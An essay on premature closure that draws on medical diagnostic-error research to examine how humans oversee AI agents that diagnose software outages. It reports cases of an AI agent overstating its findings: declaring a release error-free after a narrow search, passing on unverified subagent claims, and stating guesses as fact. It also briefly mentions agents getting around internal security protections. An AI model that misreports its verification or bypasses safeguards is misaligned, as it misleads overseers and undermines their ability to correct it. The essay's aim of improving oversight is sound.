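# How Confident AI Agent Reports Cut Short Human Investigation of Failures

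## What premature closure is in medicine and in overseeing AI agents

Premature closure is a diagnostic error in which someone reaches an explanation for a problem and stops considering reasonable alternatives while the real cause, or a second cause, is still undiscovered. The term comes from medicine, where researchers have studied the error for decades. It has become relevant to software operations because companies now use AI agents to investigate failures, and a person must then decide from the agent's written report whether the investigation is over.

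A recurring outage at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, is a good example. Alex Palcuie described it in *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, a talk to engineers in London in March 2026. Palcuie works on the team that keeps Claude running and uses Claude to help.

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and each new token depends on all the text before it. To avoid reprocessing that text for every new token, the server saves two lists of numbers for each token, a key and a value, in the key-value cache. These lists stay the same once computed. The server first processes the whole prompt in one parallel pass and fills the cache, which is called prefill. It then reads from the cache and adds one token after another, which is called decode. The cache can take up gigabytes, and according to Palcuie it breaks easily. When it breaks, the servers suddenly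 have to redo prefill for a great many prompts, and nobody has set aside the computing power for that.

On Palcuie's graphs of these outages, requests roughly double when errors appear, and later both fall together. Every time Palcuie asked Claude what had happened, it answered that request volume had risen, that this was a capacity problem, and that more servers would fix it. Palcuie had corrected it "six, seven times". An engineer can fix this for one particular outage by writing the correction into CLAUDE.md, a file of standing instructions for the model, but Palcuie expects it to confuse correlation with cause again in "the other 99 situations". In an interview for QCon London (2026), which hosted the talk, Palcuie said the model sometimes feels like "an overconfident junior".

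The graph fits both a surge in demand, which can overload servers, and a lost cache, which would itself cause the extra load, so the graph alone can't show which happened. Claude's answer that demand surged is a sensible first guess, but it included no step to tell the two explanations apart.

### How people diagnose a failure

Google's *Effective Troubleshooting*, a chapter of the company's guide for reliability engineers, sets out the usual method. It starts with a problem report, which describes what the system should be doing and what it is doing instead. Engineers then list possible causes, using measurements, logs, and their knowledge of how the system works. They test each hypothesis by comparing it with what they observe, or by changing something in a controlled way and watching the result. They repeat this until one cause is left or they can learn no more.

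Doctors work in much the same way. They call the patient's complaints and examination findings the symptoms, and the list of explanations they still consider possible the differential. *The Role of Clinical Reasoning in Diagnostic Excellence*, a 2025 teaching text from the University of California, San Francisco, describes diagnosis as a process in which the clinician builds a working diagnosis and keeps re-evaluating it as information comes in.

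A good test distinguishes between the explanations on the list, ideally ruling one group in and another out. In Google's example, an application can't reach its database, either because the network between them has failed or because the database is refusing connections. Logging in to the database with the application's credentials can rule out refused connections, and pinging the database server may rule out a network failure, depending on the firewall rules.

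The same chapter has a case in which engineers did consider rising demand and rejected it. An application's response time had grown nearly tenfold and its processor use had nearly quadrupled. Traffic had spiked, but only briefly, and the slowdown went on for days, so traffic could not explain it. The engineers also dismissed a recent change to the system as the cause, since the trouble began on a Saturday, days after the last update. In the cache outage, an engineer could have made a similar check by asking whether users were really sending more prompts or the servers were processing old ones again.

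It can be hard to know when to stop investigating. Google concedes that engineers can often find only probable causes in live systems, because several factors may have jointly produced the failure, and reproducing it may be impossible or too dangerous. Further checking also takes time and effort. Google tells engineers to restore service before looking for the root cause, so acting on an unfinished diagnosis is often correct. An engineer who adds servers to keep users online has closed prematurely only if they then close the ticket without investigating the cause.

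AI agents increasingly do the searching for the causes of failures. An agent is an AI system that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as log searches and code execution. The agent report is its written account of what it did, what it found and what caused the failure. The overseer is the person who reads the report and decides whether to accept it, act on it or keep investigating.

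*How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes how this works for the team behind Kiro, an Amazon coding tool. At 2:33 on a Sunday morning, an alarm fired because a model's responses were stalling partway through. Thirteen minutes and 35 seconds later, the agent had posted a diagnosis on the ticket. It narrowed the cause to a production bug or a capacity change, marked every competing hypothesis as ruled out, and recommended a next action. The engineer on call replied with one sentence. This is the vendor's own account of a success, and the diagnosis may well have been correct. But an engineer who reads only the diagnosis relies entirely on the agent to know which alternatives have been ruled out.

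Most cases are more routine. In Anthropic's *Claude on call*, a colleague messages the on-call engineer at ten at night because about 44 tests on a new service aren't running. The engineer asks Claude to look, and Claude traces the problem to a feature flag, a switch that turns a piece of software on or off, that was turned on that morning. Before AI agents, the engineer would have spent an hour investigating and fixing the problem.

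### The medical definition and the study behind it

*Diagnostic error in internal medicine* (Graber, Franklin and Gordon, 2005) gives the usual definition of premature closure, "the failure to continue considering reasonable alternatives after an initial diagnosis was reached". The researchers studied 100 diagnostic errors involving internists, the doctors who treat adult disease without surgery. The cases came from autopsies that contradicted the diagnosis, hospitals' quality reviews and voluntary reports. For each case, the researchers reviewed the records and, where possible, interviewed the clinicians to work out what had contributed to the error. Ninety cases involved injury to the patient, and 33 patients died.

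In seven cases they found nobody and nothing at fault. In the other 93 they identified 548 contributing factors, or 5.9 per case. Cognitive factors, meaning faults in reasoning or perception, contributed to 74% of the errors. System factors such as poor procedures, teamwork and communication contributed to 65%. *Failure to demonstrate effects of interruptions on diagnostic reasoning*, a later paper on a different question, cites this study as finding that 19% of the errors had only system causes and 28% only cognitive ones. That leaves 46% with both, once the seven no-fault cases are subtracted.

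Premature closure was the most common cognitive factor, while lack of knowledge was uncommon. *Diagnostic errors by medical students* explains that Graber and colleagues divided cognitive errors into faulty knowledge, faulty data gathering and faulty synthesis. Synthesis covers how the clinician processes information and verifies a conclusion, and most of the errors occurred there. These doctors mostly knew about the disease they missed, and they often had findings that could have led them to it.

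The study's ranking supports the claim that people very often find premature closure when they analyze known errors, but it doesn't give a rate for ordinary practice. Every case was already an error, so the study couldn't measure how often doctors stop early and turn out to be right. The cases also weren't a random sample. In addition, the reviewers knew the correct diagnosis when they judged which alternatives the doctor should have kept in mind, and hindsight makes a missed alternative look more reasonable than it did at the time.

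The word "reasonable" in the definition also matters, because a diagnosis can be wrong without anyone having closed too soon, as the seven no-fault cases show. The definition describes a process, so in principle someone can also close prematurely and be right by luck, though nobody will write up such a case. An overseer who approves a correct agent report without considering alternatives has closed prematurely, just as if the report had been wrong.

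### Telling it apart from its neighbours

Several other errors look like premature closure to an observer, and the literature doesn't always distinguish them. UCSF's table of biases, for example, lists anchoring and premature closure in a single row. Changing the details of the cache outage can isolate each error. Suppose first that an engineer is working on the outage alone, without AI.

In the simple case of premature closure, the engineer sees requests and errors rise together, concludes that demand has surged, orders servers and closes the ticket. The engineer never opens the cache statistics, which are a click away. The evidence the engineer has seen is consistent with the diagnosis but not enough to establish it.

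Suppose the engineer opens those statistics and sees that the cache has emptied, but decides that heavy traffic must have pushed the data out and continues to believe in the surge. This is anchoring, which UCSF describes as giving too much importance to something that emerged early and holding on to it despite new information. The engineer kept investigating but changed their opinion too little in response to what they found.

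Confirmation bias affects which evidence a person looks for and how they interpret it. This engineer diligently spends an hour checking processor load, queue lengths and complaints about slow answers. All of it looks bad, but a broken cache would make it look just as bad. The engineer never checks how many prompts users sent, the figure that could have disproved the theory.

In satisfaction of search, the first finding is correct, but the search stops too soon. The engineer finds and repairs the broken cache, most of the errors go away, and the investigation ends, although a badly chosen timeout setting was causing the rest. Doctors also use a broader term, search satisficing, for ending any search once something has been found, which is hard to distinguish from premature closure. The narrower term is useful for software, where failures with a single cause may be the exception. Palcuie complains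 that in its drafts of postmortems (the written reviews that follow an outage), Claude jumps to one root cause when there are usually many contributing factors.

Diagnostic momentum involves more than one person. For example, a night engineer writes "maybe demand?" in the handover notes. The morning engineer shortens this to "demand surge". By the afternoon, the ticket is headed "capacity shortage" and a manager is approving a server purchase. Nobody has seen new evidence, and each person acted sensibly on what they received.

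*From Possible to Probable to Sure to Wrong* (Newman-Toker, 2013) describes a case of premature closure. A 44-year-old man came to hospital with a headache and trouble finding words, and scans showed masses in his brain. A biopsy found signs of vasculitis, an inflammation of the blood vessels. The doctors provisionally diagnosed vasculitis, gave him steroids and another drug that suppresses the immune system, and sent him home when he improved. Over the following months, the clinicians came to treat the provisional diagnosis as certain, both in their notes and in their thinking. His scans kept getting worse, but nobody reconsidered the diagnosis. Four months after his first visit, he came back confused and struggling with language, and a second biopsy found glioblastoma, an aggressive brain cancer.

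Automation bias arises when people rely on automated systems, such as Claude in this example. Suppose the engineer has already seen the empty cache and rightly suspects it, but Claude says that demand has risen, so the engineer drops the suspicion and orders servers. Psychologists call this an error of commission, which means following automated advice despite evidence against it. In an error of omission, people miss a problem because the automation didn't flag it. The engineer would make this error by assuming the cache was healthy because no alarm had gone off, when no alarm was monitoring it.

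Real incidents often combine these, and the case of the man with the brain tumour involved at least three. Separating them is still useful because a remedy for one may do little for another. Asking "what else could this be?" might help an engineer who never thought of the cache, but it would help much less if the engineer had looked at the cache and explained the evidence away.

### When the agent closes first

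In the medical definition of premature closure, the same doctor searches for a diagnosis and stops too early. When an AI agent investigates and a human decides, the error can involve both of them.

The agent looks at the symptoms, forms one or more hypotheses, runs some checks and stops too soon. It then writes a report that gives its conclusion and the supporting evidence, but may include little or nothing about the checks it never ran. When the overseer accepts the report, they also stop looking for alternatives, possibly without ever having considered any.

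There is decent evidence that AI agents stop gathering information too early. *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (Braitsch, Schmalbrock et al., 2026) tested 32 models on 20 difficult blood-cancer cases. Most medical tests of AI provide all the facts at the start, but here the models had to request them one item at a time. In each of three rounds, they requested information and then gave a diagnosis and a treatment plan. They obtained about 57% of the available information in the first two rounds but only 26% in the last, which held the genetic results that should decide the treatment. Several models requested only one or two items in that round before answering. Models that obtained a larger share of the information tended to be more accurate overall (correlation 0.69).

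All 32 models were weakest at reasoning about the differential, the list of possible diagnoses, where they averaged 43.6%, against 66.6% for the diagnosis itself. In 323 runs the model's first diagnosis was wrong or only partly right, and in 212 of these the model had not corrected it by the end. Correction rates varied widely. Claude Opus 4.5 corrected all six of its flawed first diagnoses, while Qwen3 Next 80B corrected one of 14.

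Braitsch and colleagues conclude that the models' main limitation is in seeking information and that medical knowledge is a lesser problem. Graber and colleagues found something similar in doctors. The labels for specific errors call for some caution, because a review of the models' written reasoning found named errors in only 89 of 1,008 evaluations. The most common were search satisficing, premature closure and anchoring. The information the models failed to ask for is stronger evidence than these labels. The exact rates have probably dated, since more recent models in the sample scored higher and the best performer, Claude Opus 4.6, has since had successors.

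Premature closure also occurs in AI agents. *DoGBench* (2026), which tests agents on writing documentation for software users, examined the step-by-step logs behind 1,267 submissions to find out why the documents went wrong. It uses the term premature closure for moving from investigation to drafting too soon, and found that this appeared across many of the causes it identified. It also found no clear relationship between the type of failure and the length of the log. An agent can take many steps and still stop investigating too soon, so a long log may mislead overseers who take it as a sign of thorough work.

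*Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (Riddell, Riddell and colleagues, 2026) covers failures closer to the cache outage. It reports 48,000 simulated diagnoses of cloud software failures by six openly available models, with a focus on faults that spread, where the symptom appears several components away from the cause. Premature commitment to a hypothesis is one of the 16 reasoning failures it catalogues. The agents had to return a ranked list of possible causes, each with the path by which the fault would have spread, so an agent's report can include a differential diagnosis if someone asks for one.

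As for overseers, Palcuie says in the talk that new team members are immediately swayed by Claude's answer about capacity. This sounds plausible, but it is one engineer's impression, not a measurement, and experiments on people who receive wrong AI advice are a better guide to how often it happens. Palcuie rejected Claude's mistaken answer because of having seen this outage "too many times in the past year". The alternative explanation came from that experience, not from the agent's report. Newcomers lack such experience, and Palcuie worries that they will stay inexperienced if agents take over the easier incidents on which engineers used to learn.

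Humans can also stop investigating earlier than the agent would. On New Year's Eve, Claude Opus 4.5 began returning server errors, and Palcuie asked Claude to investigate. Within seconds it found a bug in the image-handling code. Palcuie admits that a human investigation would have ended there, with a ticket for the team responsible. Claude kept running queries and found that the failing requests each contained exactly 22 images and came from about 200 accounts. These were part of a batch of roughly 4,000 accounts created in the same period, and the other 3,800 had not yet sent anything. The activity was fraud. The bug was also real, but stopping there would have been satisfaction of search on the human's part.

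The man with the brain tumour is a medical example of the two-party form. The pathologist who examined the first biopsy was unsure, and Newman-Toker points out that the doctors treating him were never properly told of that doubt. Graber's scheme counts poor communication as a system factor, so this case had both a cognitive and a system cause. Nearly half of the 100 cases also combined the two kinds, though the system factor was not always communication. Both problems can also occur in an agent report, when the agent stops early and its account leaves out how early it stopped.

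The same case shows how acting on an inherited conclusion can produce misleading evidence for it. The patient felt better on steroids, and his doctors took this as support for vasculitis. But steroids also reduce the swelling around brain tumours, so the improvement did little to show which disease he had. Adding servers could mislead an overseer in the same way. The servers would relieve an overload whatever had caused it, so the errors might well subside while the cache was still broken, and the overseer would seem to have proof that demand was the problem.

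## When stopping a search is too early

Nearly every investigation stops with something left unchecked. In their essay *Kairos in diagnostics*, Hofmann and Wiesing (2024) describe how doctors can stop too early, missing information that could have helped the patient, or too late, after ordering tests that couldn't add anything useful and may have delayed treatment. So stopping with an alternative untested is premature only if another check was worth making.

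### The value of one more check

Decision analysts work this out by calculating the value of information, which is how much someone can expect to save by finding something out before acting. For an overseer who is reading an agent report, a simple version of the rule is to make another check as long as

q × d × L > c

Here q is the chance that the report is wrong, d is the chance that the check would expose the error if there is one, L is the loss the overseer avoids by catching the error now, and c is the effort the check takes. L and c have to be in the same unit, such as hours of engineers' time.

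In the cache outage, Claude reports that demand has surged, and the overseer thinks there is a 10% chance that this is wrong. Acting on a wrong report would waste 40 hours on setting up servers that don't fix the problem and dealing with the next outage. The overseer could spend an hour comparing the number of prompts users sent with the number the servers processed. If the report is wrong, this check has a 60% chance of exposing it. The check would therefore save an average of 0.10 × 0.6 × 40 = 2.4 hours and take one, so the overseer should do it.

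If the check finds nothing, the report becomes more credible and the next check is worth less. Suppose 100 of 1,000 such reports are wrong. The check catches 60 of them, which leaves 40 wrong reports among the remaining 940, or 4.3%. Another check of the same quality catches 24 of those 40, which leaves 16 among 916, or 1.7%.

| Check | Chance the report is wrong beforehand | Value of the check | Cost |
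|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10% | 2.40 hours | 1 hour |
| Second | 4.3% | 1.02 hours | 1 hour |
| Third | 1.7% | 0.42 hours | 1 hour |

The overseer should therefore stop after two checks. The calculation assumes that checks never flag a correct report as wrong and that they are independent, meaning that an error missed by one check is no more likely to be missed by the next.

Now suppose that Claude states 98% confidence and the overseer believes it. Then q is 0.02, and the overseer makes no checks because the first would save only 0.48 hours on average, less than the hour it takes. With these values of d and L, a one-hour check saves time on average only if more than one report in 24 is wrong, so an overseer who trusts the stated confidence will not check at all when it is above about 96%. That is the right decision if 98% is accurate. But if reports like this one are really wrong 10% of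 the time, which someone would have to measure, the overseer's reasoning is correct but the value of q is too low. The overseer would then lose an average of four hours per report by accepting every report unchecked, compared with about 2.6 hours by making up to two checks.

Nearly all of that saving comes from the first check, so an overseer who makes no checks loses a lot. The second check saves 1.02 hours and takes one hour, so skipping it loses only about a minute.

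The rule needs probabilities, which people are bad at estimating. A UCSF course text warns that different physicians give widely different probabilities for the same written case, and that asking them for a clinical decision may produce more consistent answers than asking for a number. Similarly, instead of estimating q, an overseer can ask whether more than one in 24 reports like this would turn out wrong. This still takes judgment, but the overseer only has to decide whether the error rate is above that threshold.

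False alarms reduce the value of checking. Suppose the check wrongly flags 5% of correct reports, and each false alarm takes ten hours to clear up. The first check is then worth about 1.95 hours and is still justified, but the second is worth about 0.6 hours and no longer is.

The stakes matter even more. In Anthropic's example of the 44 tests that weren't running because of a feature flag, a wrong diagnosis might waste two hours. With the same q and d, a check would be worth about seven minutes. Switching the flag back and rerunning a test could easily be worthwhile, but spending an hour reading logs would not. During a live outage, c also includes the harm to users while they wait, which is why Google has engineers restore service first. Once service is back, c is much lower, and it may be worth resuming a search that engineers were right to pause.

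Hofmann and Wiesing point out that a doctor who reaches a diagnosis too early can still wait before treating, but nobody can recover the time lost to a late diagnosis. They also warn that early information tends to lead to early action. An overseer can act on a provisional diagnosis fairly safely if the action is easy to undo and the ticket stays open.

### Hard cases for the rule

Suppose the overseer checks Claude's report by rerunning Claude's query. The same graph comes back, with requests and errors rising together. The query was fine, but Claude misinterpreted the result, so d is close to zero. At d = 0.02, the check is worth about five minutes. False confidence is a bigger problem than the wasted time. An overseer who assumes d is 0.6 for each rerun will believe after two of them that the chance of error has fallen to 1.7%, when it is still 9.6%.

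A milder version of this is common. Two dashboards that draw on the same faulty log will tend to miss the same errors, so if one finds nothing, the other is less likely to find anything. By contrast, some checks are useful only together. Counting the prompts that users sent may reveal nothing until someone also counts the prompts the servers processed. The overseer should treat such a pair as a single check and count the work both require, because neither would pass the test alone.

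A failure with two causes is harder, because the report can be correct but incomplete. Suppose the agent reports a broken cache and the overseer confirms it from the cache statistics, but a bad timeout setting is also causing errors. If q is only the chance that the named cause is wrong, it is now near zero and the overseer would stop searching too early. So q must also include the chance that the report leaves something out. Checking the cache again can't reveal a bad timeout, but the overseer could see whether errors return to their normal level after the repair. If there is a 15% chance of another cause, a one-hour check would find it half the time, and missing it would waste 20 hours, then the check saves 1.5 hours on average. That is more than the hour it takes, so the overseer should make it.

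People tend to neglect this second question. In *The fallacy of a single diagnosis*, Redelmeier and Shafir (2023) gave health professionals and members of the public a scenario about a patient with symptoms that suggested COVID-19. Having one diagnosis made people overlook another. Radiologists also miss second abnormalities. A cause that explains all the symptoms does make a second one less likely, but finding a cause shouldn't reassure anyone about symptoms it doesn't explain.

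Under both the rule and the medical definition, an overseer can stop too early even when the report is correct by luck. If Claude guesses that demand surged and is right, an overseer who accepts the report unchecked has still stopped too early, because at the time the report had a 10% chance of being wrong and a one-hour check was worth 2.4 hours. The report would be right nine times out of ten, which makes the habit hard to notice. Each correct report may also lower the overseer's estimate of q, although nobody has checked whether the agent could tell a surge from a broken cache.

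An overseer can also be wrong about the cause without having stopped too early. About one in 57 of the reports that pass two good checks is still wrong, and the overseer may accept it.

### Whether "premature" is only a verdict of hindsight

Many doctors doubt that this distinction holds in practice, because people seem to call a stop premature only after learning that the diagnosis was wrong. *Premature closure? Not so fast* (Dhaliwal, 2017) is a well-known statement of this doubt. Doctors often stop looking once they find a good match, and when they are right, colleagues are more likely to admire their efficiency than to call the stop premature. A letter responding to the commentary credits Dhaliwal with refuting "the hypothesis of special cause", the idea that wrong diagnoses must come from a different kind of thinking than right ones. If the thinking is the same, then "premature closure"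 describes how a case ended but can't explain why it ended that way.

Dhaliwal was commenting on an experiment that supports the objection. In *Is bias in the eye of the beholder?*, Zwaan, Monteiro and Sherbino (2016) sent eight ambiguous cases to physicians who belonged to a society for improving diagnosis. The physicians couldn't agree on which biases were present, and they reported twice as many when a case's ending implied that the diagnosis was wrong.

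Plaum, Visser and colleagues (2024), in *Using case vignettes to study the presence of outcome, hindsight, and implicit bias*, found a similar effect among 191 Dutch physicians. The physicians rated the care in four written cases, each presented with a good outcome, a bad outcome or no outcome, assigned at random. In a case of abdominal pain, 88% rated the care adequate after a good outcome, 84% when no outcome was given, and 44% after a bad one. In a chest pain case chosen as an example of poor care, the good outcome had the larger effect, raising the share who found the care adequate to 24%, from 8% among those who weren't told the outcome. Only the case with excellent care got similar ratings whatever the outcome.

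So reviewers judge unlucky decisions too harshly and lucky ones too leniently, and a team that reviews only its failures will get a distorted picture of how its overseers stop. But this is a problem with how people apply the word. Hofmann and Wiesing argue for a better standard, that a diagnostic decision must be judged by what was known when the doctor made it. The stopping rule meets this standard, since an overseer can estimate q, d, L and c before anyone knows the answer. A reviewer could do the same by reading the agent report and the list of available checks with the outcome hidden. Plaum and colleagues suggest evaluating cases regardless of how they turned out, which would also reveal the lucky stops.

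Hiding the outcome does throw away some information. *Hindsight Bias is not a Bias* gives the example of jurors who must estimate how likely a derailment was on a dangerous stretch of railway, given the evidence available beforehand. Jurors who know that a train derailed give higher estimates. Hedden argues that this is often rational, because people can't be sure they weighed the earlier evidence correctly, and the derailment suggests that if they made a mistake, they probably set the risk too low.

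Suppose an overseer thinks there is a three-in-four chance that a certain kind of agent report is wrong 5% of the time, and a one-in-four chance that it is wrong 25% of the time. The average is 10%. When one of these reports turns out to be wrong, the higher rate becomes more likely, and the overseer should raise the estimate for the next report to 17.5%. The overseer shouldn't be blamed for having used 10% earlier if nothing available at the time pointed to a higher figure.

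Hedden's argument doesn't justify the Dutch ratings. Physicians who weren't told how the case ended put the risk of a bad outcome at 15%, so one bad outcome is weak evidence about the care.

*Assessing the evidence for outcome bias and hindsight bias* (2024) replies more broadly to Hedden. It argues that psychologists often recognize that outcomes can be evidence and design their studies to account for this, and that ample evidence of both biases remains.

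There is also some evidence of early stopping that doesn't depend on judging afterwards who was right. In *Premature closure underlies bias in medical diagnosis in students*, Al Essa, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) gave 58 fourth-year medical students 12 written cases. Some cases contained a distracting finding, which fitted the correct diagnosis but also pointed to a different disease. Students were quicker on these cases and spent less time on each word. This suggests that they settled early, since weighing two diagnoses against each other should have taken longer. Reading speed is only indirect evidence that they stopped considering alternatives.

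Norman (2026), in *The stories the data can tell*, is skeptical even of this. Students got 27% of the cases right without the distracting finding, 17% when it came late and 11% when it came early. Norman points out that the finding was real clinical information, and that a program that calculated the probabilities perfectly would also have moved toward the wrong disease. But such a program would give the same answer wherever the finding appeared, so Norman's point doesn't explain the gap between 17% and 11%, which Norman considers small.

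Norman, like Al Essa and colleagues, treats premature closure as a label for how someone arrives at a wrong diagnosis. Al Essa and colleagues trace it to physicians' confidence in a misleading early hypothesis, which corresponds to a low q in the stopping rule. The overseer who believed the 98% made no error in deciding when to stop, so telling them to keep an open mind would not address the problem.

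### Physicians who change their minds

In *Swapping Horses Midstream*, Eva, Link and colleagues (2010) tested what makes physicians change their minds about a diagnosis. They showed 256 practicing physicians a video of a simulated patient with possible coronary heart disease and asked for a first impression halfway through and a final diagnosis at the end.

Physicians were more likely to switch if they were less experienced, if their first impression was something other than heart disease, or if they didn't ask about the patient's cardiac history. The researchers found no link between switching and the hypotheses physicians generated, the additional information they wanted, or how certain they had been.

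Changing the diagnosis was often a mistake. According to ALiEM, an emergency medicine site that reviewed the study, 66% of the more experienced physicians had correctly named heart disease by the halfway point, compared with 55% of the less experienced. The two groups switched from a wrong first impression to heart disease about equally often, but the less experienced physicians more often abandoned that diagnosis after getting it right.

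As with false alarms, more information can lead an overseer to reject a correct report, and an inexperienced overseer may be more vulnerable to this. Eva and colleagues conclude that experience matters more for diagnostic flexibility than considering extra diagnoses or collecting extra information. That is a broad conclusion to draw from a single case, especially one in which the obvious diagnosis was correct, so people who kept their first diagnosis were usually right. If the case had started with misleading evidence, the people who switched might have done better.

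The finding on certainty is also in dispute. In *Influences of early diagnostic suggestions on clinical reasoning*, physicians changed their initial diagnosis 48% of the time, and each additional point of initial certainty was associated with about 20% lower odds of a change.

### Whether people should still investigate routine incidents

If experience lets an overseer tell a good report from a bad one, it matters where that experience comes from. Engineers have traditionally gained much of it from routine incidents. In August and September 2026, three engineers published conflicting views on whether people should keep handling those incidents.

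In *On-Call Is Now Theatre*, Tane (2026) argues that agents should take over as first responders. Companies designed their alerts and on-call rotations around scarce human attention, Tane says, so they set alarm thresholds high to avoid waking engineers and ignore small warning signs. An agent can look at all of them. In Tane's scheme, the agent closes false alarms and explains why. For real problems, it investigates several hypotheses in parallel and proposes a code fix, with evidence, for an engineer to accept or reject. It pages a person only for something new that it can't solve. Tane describes the engineer's remaining job as "Judgement, not archaeology", and is building a company, Polylane, on this idea.

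The stopping rule supports much of this. When an agent can make a check for a few cents, c is tiny and many more checks become worthwhile, including some that wouldn't justify waking an engineer. It is also hard to justify spending an hour of an engineer's time on an alert that is nearly always harmless. Companies are already moving this way. Anthropic, for example, uses Claude as the first responder for failures in the systems that build and release its software.

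Tane also proposes a test of whether an agent is ready. A team picks its noisiest alert, gives an agent read access to the logs, and has it post its diagnosis before any engineer looks. After two weeks, the team counts how often an engineer concluded anything the agent hadn't. The test is easy to run and more teams should try it, but it's biased in the agent's favor, because engineers who have read the diagnosis may simply adopt it. They should write down their own conclusion before reading the agent's. The sample is also small. If the alert fires 30 times and the engineers never disagree with the agent, a true error rate of 10% is still just about compatible with that result. The team would need about 70 agreements in a row to be reasonably confident that the rate is below one in 24. Results from a noisy alert are also a poor guide to how the agent would handle serious incidents.

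Hochstein (2026), in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, replied a day later. Hochstein, who writes about software failures, accepts that agents will fix many incidents but worries about the complex ones they can't fix. Tane expects the agent to page someone at that point, while Hochstein expects it to try a repair that makes things worse, and perhaps to keep trying. People would then join late and have to understand both the original failure and the agent's changes. They might even have to fight the agent for control. As evidence that agents act in ways people don't anticipate, Hochstein cites a security incident in which OpenAI's agents used previously unknown software flaws to get around internal protections and finish their work.

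The disagreement between them depends on whether an agent can tell when it's out of its depth. An agent that has settled too early on the wrong cause has, by its own account, nothing to escalate. Each failed repair then raises L and may destroy evidence that a check would have used, which lowers d. Hochstein doesn't estimate how often this scenario would happen, but a team can take precautions without an estimate. In *'My Boss Wants Me to Pick an AI SRE Tool'* (Salter, 2026), a published question-and-answer session, the incident specialist Beth Adele Long recommends giving AI read-only access during incidents, since any access powerful enough to be useful is probably also dangerous. This would prevent the agent from making repeated repairs on its own, though a person could still approve a bad one.

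People who build or discuss these tools for a living disagree about whether to put them on call. In *Can AI Take Your On-Call Shift?* (2026), a November episode of the podcast DevOps Paradox, Nawaz Dhandala, founder of the monitoring company OneUptime, said he would put an agent on call today but would not have six months earlier. The host, Darin Pope, didn't think he could. Pope worried that an agent that finds a crash caused by a missing value might only add a line of code to check for it, which would stop the crash without anyone learning why the value was missing.

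Kalache (2026), in *AI handles incidents, engineers lose touch with their systems*, argues that as agents resolve more routine incidents, engineers will gradually become less prepared for the hard ones, because routine incidents are where they safely learn how their systems behave. Kalache takes this argument from Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper on the ironies of automation. Bainbridge argued that automation removes operators' practice but leaves them responsible for abnormal situations, so they need more training than before. Kalache predicts that average resolution times will fall while resolution times for complex incidents rise sharply. There is no data for this prediction yet.

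Kalache wants engineers to rehearse outages the way pilots rehearse engine failures, and doubts that reading an agent's explanation is a substitute. Modern turbine engines shut down in flight less than once per 100,000 hours, so many pilots never experience it outside a simulator, yet US captains must complete recurrent training or a proficiency check every six months. TransAsia Airways Flight 235 shows the danger of mishandling an engine problem. The crew misidentified which engine had the problem, and the plane crashed 117 seconds after the first warning. Kalache has a commercial interest in the proposal, because he works at Rootly, which has helped develop an outage simulator, but Bainbridge recommended simulation and regular hands-on control long before that product existed.

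Under the stopping rule, a loss of practice could let more errors through even when nobody stops too early. Suppose an overseer who has lost touch with the system has only a 30% chance of exposing a wrong report with an hour's check, instead of 60%. The first check is worth 1.2 hours, but the second is worth only 0.87, less than the hour it takes, so the overseer is right to stop after one. Of the reports that pass, 7.2% are still wrong, about four times the 1.7% left after two checks by the more practiced overseer.

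An overseer who applies the rule to one incident at a time will never see a reason to prevent this, because the benefit of practice comes in later incidents. A team could therefore pick some routine incidents at random and have engineers diagnose them before reading the agent's report. Most of those hours wouldn't help resolve the incidents, but they would keep the engineers in practice and give the team its own estimate of q, which a simulator can't provide.

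## Why an agent's report can sound more certain than its evidence

Agents rarely state how likely their reports are to be wrong, so the overseer usually has to guess from the wording. That works only if the agent writes differently about things it has checked and things it has assumed. In some of the records Anthropic has published of its own models at work, the agent used the same confident wording for both.

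### A release that Claude called healthy

The fullest account is in Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5, published with the model in June 2026, which describes how the company tested it. An Anthropic employee had just switched on a change to a live system and asked Claude to watch for problems. After about six minutes of data, Claude reported that the release looked healthy, with "no error signal at all". An hour later it still found no reason to switch the change off, but left that decision to the employee.

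Claude had searched the logs for one type of error and found none. Its search could not match the 77,000 errors of another type that had accumulated under different names. The search result was accurate, but Claude reported that there were no errors, without limiting the claim to the type it had searched for.

Once it was clear there was an incident, Claude estimated that it had affected between 37,000 and 54,000 requests. The real number was around a million, roughly 20 times as many. Claude had counted log entries that the system writes when a response finishes, so it missed requests that users gave up on or that reached the one-hour limit. Those were the requests the incident had hit hardest. Human analysts make this mistake too, and a reader could not have spotted it from the figure alone.

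Claude then listed a third type of error as part of the incident. The employee found this odd and asked whether Claude was sure. The alert for that error had fired at 21:34, about three and a half minutes before the change went live, so the change couldn't have caused it. The claim had come from a subagent, another instance of Claude that the main one had given part of the work. The subagent had included the time of the alert, but Claude passed the claim on without noticing that the alert came before the change.

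By the end of the review, Claude acknowledged that the employee's doubts had revealed a real mistake three times. It said the correct explanation had been in the data all along, but its prose "kept compressing away the load-bearing detail". This plausibly describes what happens when an agent shortens a long investigation into a few sentences, but Claude gave this explanation after the fact, and language models can be wrong about why they made a mistake.

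In the exchange about the third error, the employee noticed that the story didn't fit together, without offering new evidence or running a query. Under the stopping rule, this is about as good as a check can get, because it takes seconds and can expose a serious error. But it only works for someone who knows roughly what such an incident should look like, so a new team member might have missed the problem.

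### The count from 886 sessions

Anthropic found this case in a sample of 886 day-to-day uses of a nearly finished version of Mythos 5. The company had Claude read the transcripts with two prompts. With one, Claude looked for unambiguous problems that seemed fixable. With the other, it looked for mistakes that a competent employee wouldn't make and that would surprise colleagues. Anthropic then grouped similar issues and published the size of each group, with examples it chose partly for their severity.

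In 41 of the 886 sessions, Claude stated an unverified guess as fact. In 16, it reported work as done or verified when it wasn't, and in three, it invented important details. Together these account for at most 60 sessions (6.8%), since the groups may overlap.

The 41 sessions are about one in 22. This is just above the one-in-24 threshold at which an hour's check became worthwhile in the cache example, but the two numbers aren't comparable because the threshold is a value of q, the chance that a report is wrong. Many of the sessions probably involved no failure to diagnose, since staff also used the model to write code and translate prompts. A guess stated as fact may also turn out to be right. The release session, which ran to at least 482 turns and contained several serious errors, counts the same as a session with one small slip.

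The screening method probably also missed some cases. In the release case, the transcript contains the employee's objections and Claude's admissions, which make the errors easy for a second reader to find. If nobody challenges a wrong report, the transcript may look like a success. Claude could also have flagged some harmless guesses, which would inflate the count, but unchallenged errors seem like the larger source of error in the count.

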